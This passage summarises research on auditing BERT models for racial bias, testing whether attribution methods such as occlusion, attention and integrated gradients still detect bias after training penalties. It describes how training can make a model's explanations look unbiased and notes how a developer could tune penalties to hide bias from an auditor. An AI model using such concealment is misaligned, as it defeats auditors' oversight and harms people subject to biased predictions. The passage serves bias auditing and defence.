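Developers can train a model to give explanations that look unbiased while the model remains biased, so a penalty on attributions could hide the bias from an auditor. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the detection test on versions of BERT they had trained with penalties to reduce racial bias.

Occlusion and most L2 methods still tracked unfair predictions about as well as before, and sometimes better. Attention was much less reliable, especially when the penalty had also used attention. Integrated gradients became less effective when the penalty used gradients. A penalty seems to do the most damage to methods similar to the one it targets, so an auditor should prefer a method that the developers did not use in training. Swapping the groups directly is safer still, since developers may not disclose which method they used.

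The researchers, however, chose the strength of each penalty to make predictions fairer, not to get past an auditor. A developer who wanted to hide a bias would choose a strength that kept the predictions as they were, and could also penalise occlusion and the L2 gradient together. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not hold against deliberate manipulation.
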